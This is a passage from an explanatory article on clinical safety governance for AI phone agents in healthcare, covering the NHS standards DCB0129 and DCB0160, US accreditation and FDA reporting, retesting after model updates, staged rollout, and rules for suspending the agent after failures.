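A mandatory checklist might have saved Ruth, because the agent would have asked whether she felt unwell before booking anything. The vendor can build that checklist, but only the clinic can make sure a nurse is free when a caller reports feeling unwell.

The National Health Service in England formally divides this work between the makers of health software, who follow standard DCB0129, and the organisations that use it, who follow DCB0160. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable. For the hazard "the agent books a routine appointment for a patient with an emergency",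 the maker's log might list words the agent failed to pick up as a cause and a question the agent must always ask as a control. The hospital's log would add its own causes, such as a nurse line that closes at six. The standards predate generative agents and don't set an acceptable rate of missed emergencies, but they make a named clinician responsible for deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

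American hospitals have a looser arrangement. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The two organisations asked hospitals to set up AI governance, monitor the AI's quality after launch, assess risk and bias, train staff, and report safety events confidentially, for example to a patient safety organisation. Federal law protects many such reports from use in lawsuits, which should make hospitals more willing to share them. The guidance was voluntary when published, so hospitals could ignore it without losing their accreditation.

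If the agent is a medical device, its maker must normally report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths within ten working days. An agent sold only for booking is probably not a device, so a federal regulator might never learn of Ruth's heart attack, even though the same fault could exist at every hospital that uses the agent. A contract can partly make up for this by requiring the vendor to tell all its customers about a serious fault within, say, 24 hours.

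### Testing again after an update

Hippocratic AI announced Polaris 3.0 in March 2025, Polaris 4 in November 2025 and Polaris 5.0 in April 2026. The published test of 306,965 interactions only covers versions up to 3.0. The company has continued testing, and on its *Built For Trust* page it now reports a total of more than 725,000 test calls, as well as 99.95% accuracy on drug safety for Polaris 5.0. It also claims that results from live calls match those from simulated ones, but doesn't give the two sets of figures side by side.

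A system's overall accuracy can improve while its most dangerous errors become more common, so a hospital that looks only at the rate of correct advice could miss the increase. In the 2025 preprint, correct advice rose from 96.79% in Polaris 1.0 to 98.75% in Polaris 2.0, but advice that could cause severe harm also rose, from 0.06% to 0.10%. The later paper gives the severe-harm rate for Polaris 1.0 as 0.32%, which would mean that the rate fell with the update. The apparent increase could also be due to a reporting error or chance.

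Small changes also need testing. A new speech recogniser may recognise "fifteen" more accurately but make more mistakes with "no". An instruction to be more concise could lead the agent to drop its follow-up questions, and a supplier could update a language model without changing its name. The clinic's contract should therefore require notice of every change to the models, instructions, rules or tools, and let the clinic keep the old version until testing is finished.

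For each change to the system, the clinic or vendor can run the old and new versions on the same set of recordings. The set should include every serious failure that audits have found, so Ruth's sentence would stay in it permanently. Each test should start from the audio and run several times, because the agent's replies vary. Detecting a change in rare failures takes a large set. To detect an increase in missed emergencies from 2% to 4%, testers would need about 1,140 emergency recordings for each version under the usual statistical assumptions, or somewhat fewer if both versions get the same recordings.

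Testing a conversation requires actors or simulated patients, because the patient in a recording can't answer a new question from the agent. If the new version passes, the clinic can route 1% of live calls to it for a few days while nurses review many of them, then 10%, then all. The clinic should keep the old version available so staff can switch back within minutes.

Included Health, an American company with its own AI assistant for patients, concludes from its experience that testing before launch isn't enough and that people must keep reviewing quality as the system changes. Callers' questions can also change suddenly, such as in a flu season or after a drug recall, so even an unchanged agent may get questions its tests didn't cover.

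For agents that are medical devices, the FDA lets makers submit a plan for future changes. Once the FDA authorises the plan, makers can introduce the listed changes without a new application for each one, provided they follow the agreed tests. Hospitals could sensibly ask for a similar plan from vendors whose agents aren't devices.

### When to switch the agent off

Managers will find it hard to suspend an agent that shortens queues and saves money, so the clinic should write its rules before launch. Poursoltan and colleagues list several possible responses to bad results, including revising the escalation criteria, narrowing the agent's tasks, pausing it or withdrawing it permanently. The table gives examples of rules a clinic could use to apply these responses.

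| Finding | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| One missed emergency whose cause could recur | Staff take all calls of that type until the repair has passed its tests |
| The agent reveals health information to the wrong person | The agent stops giving out health information but can still take messages |
| Nobody answers urgent transfers within the time limit | Staff or an outside nurse line take symptom calls during those hours |
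| An essential safety check stops working | The agent plays a fixed message with emergency instructions and transfers the caller |
| The system stops saving records | The agent takes no new calls, because nobody could investigate a failure |
| Audits find more missed symptoms than the preset limit | The safety officer investigates within a day and can narrow the agent's tasks |

The last rule has to allow for chance, since small numbers vary from month to month. If an audit normally finds two missed symptoms a month, it will find five or more in about one month out of 19 even when nothing has changed. Five is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that the agent has become worse. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first rule, because a single missed heart attack with a known, repeatable cause is enough to act on.

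Suspending an agent can also harm patients. WellSpan's agent handles more than half of the primary care appointments made by phone. It talks for about 850 hours a week, which the company equates to 28 full-time call centre staff. If WellSpan switched the agent off on a Monday morning, thousands of callers could wait on hold, including some with urgent symptoms. A hospital in this position may keep a faulty agent running because it has no other way to answer the phone.

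The hospital can make the agent easy to suspend one task at a time. If the fault affects only symptom calls, the agent can keep handling calls about directions and opening hours, which frees staff to answer patients who feel ill. The hospital can also arrange temporary cover from an outside nurse line and practise the changeover once or twice a year. Before the agent resumes a suspended task, the clinical safety officer, not the manager whose budget depends on the agent, should listen to the repaired version handle the calls that the earlier version got wrong.
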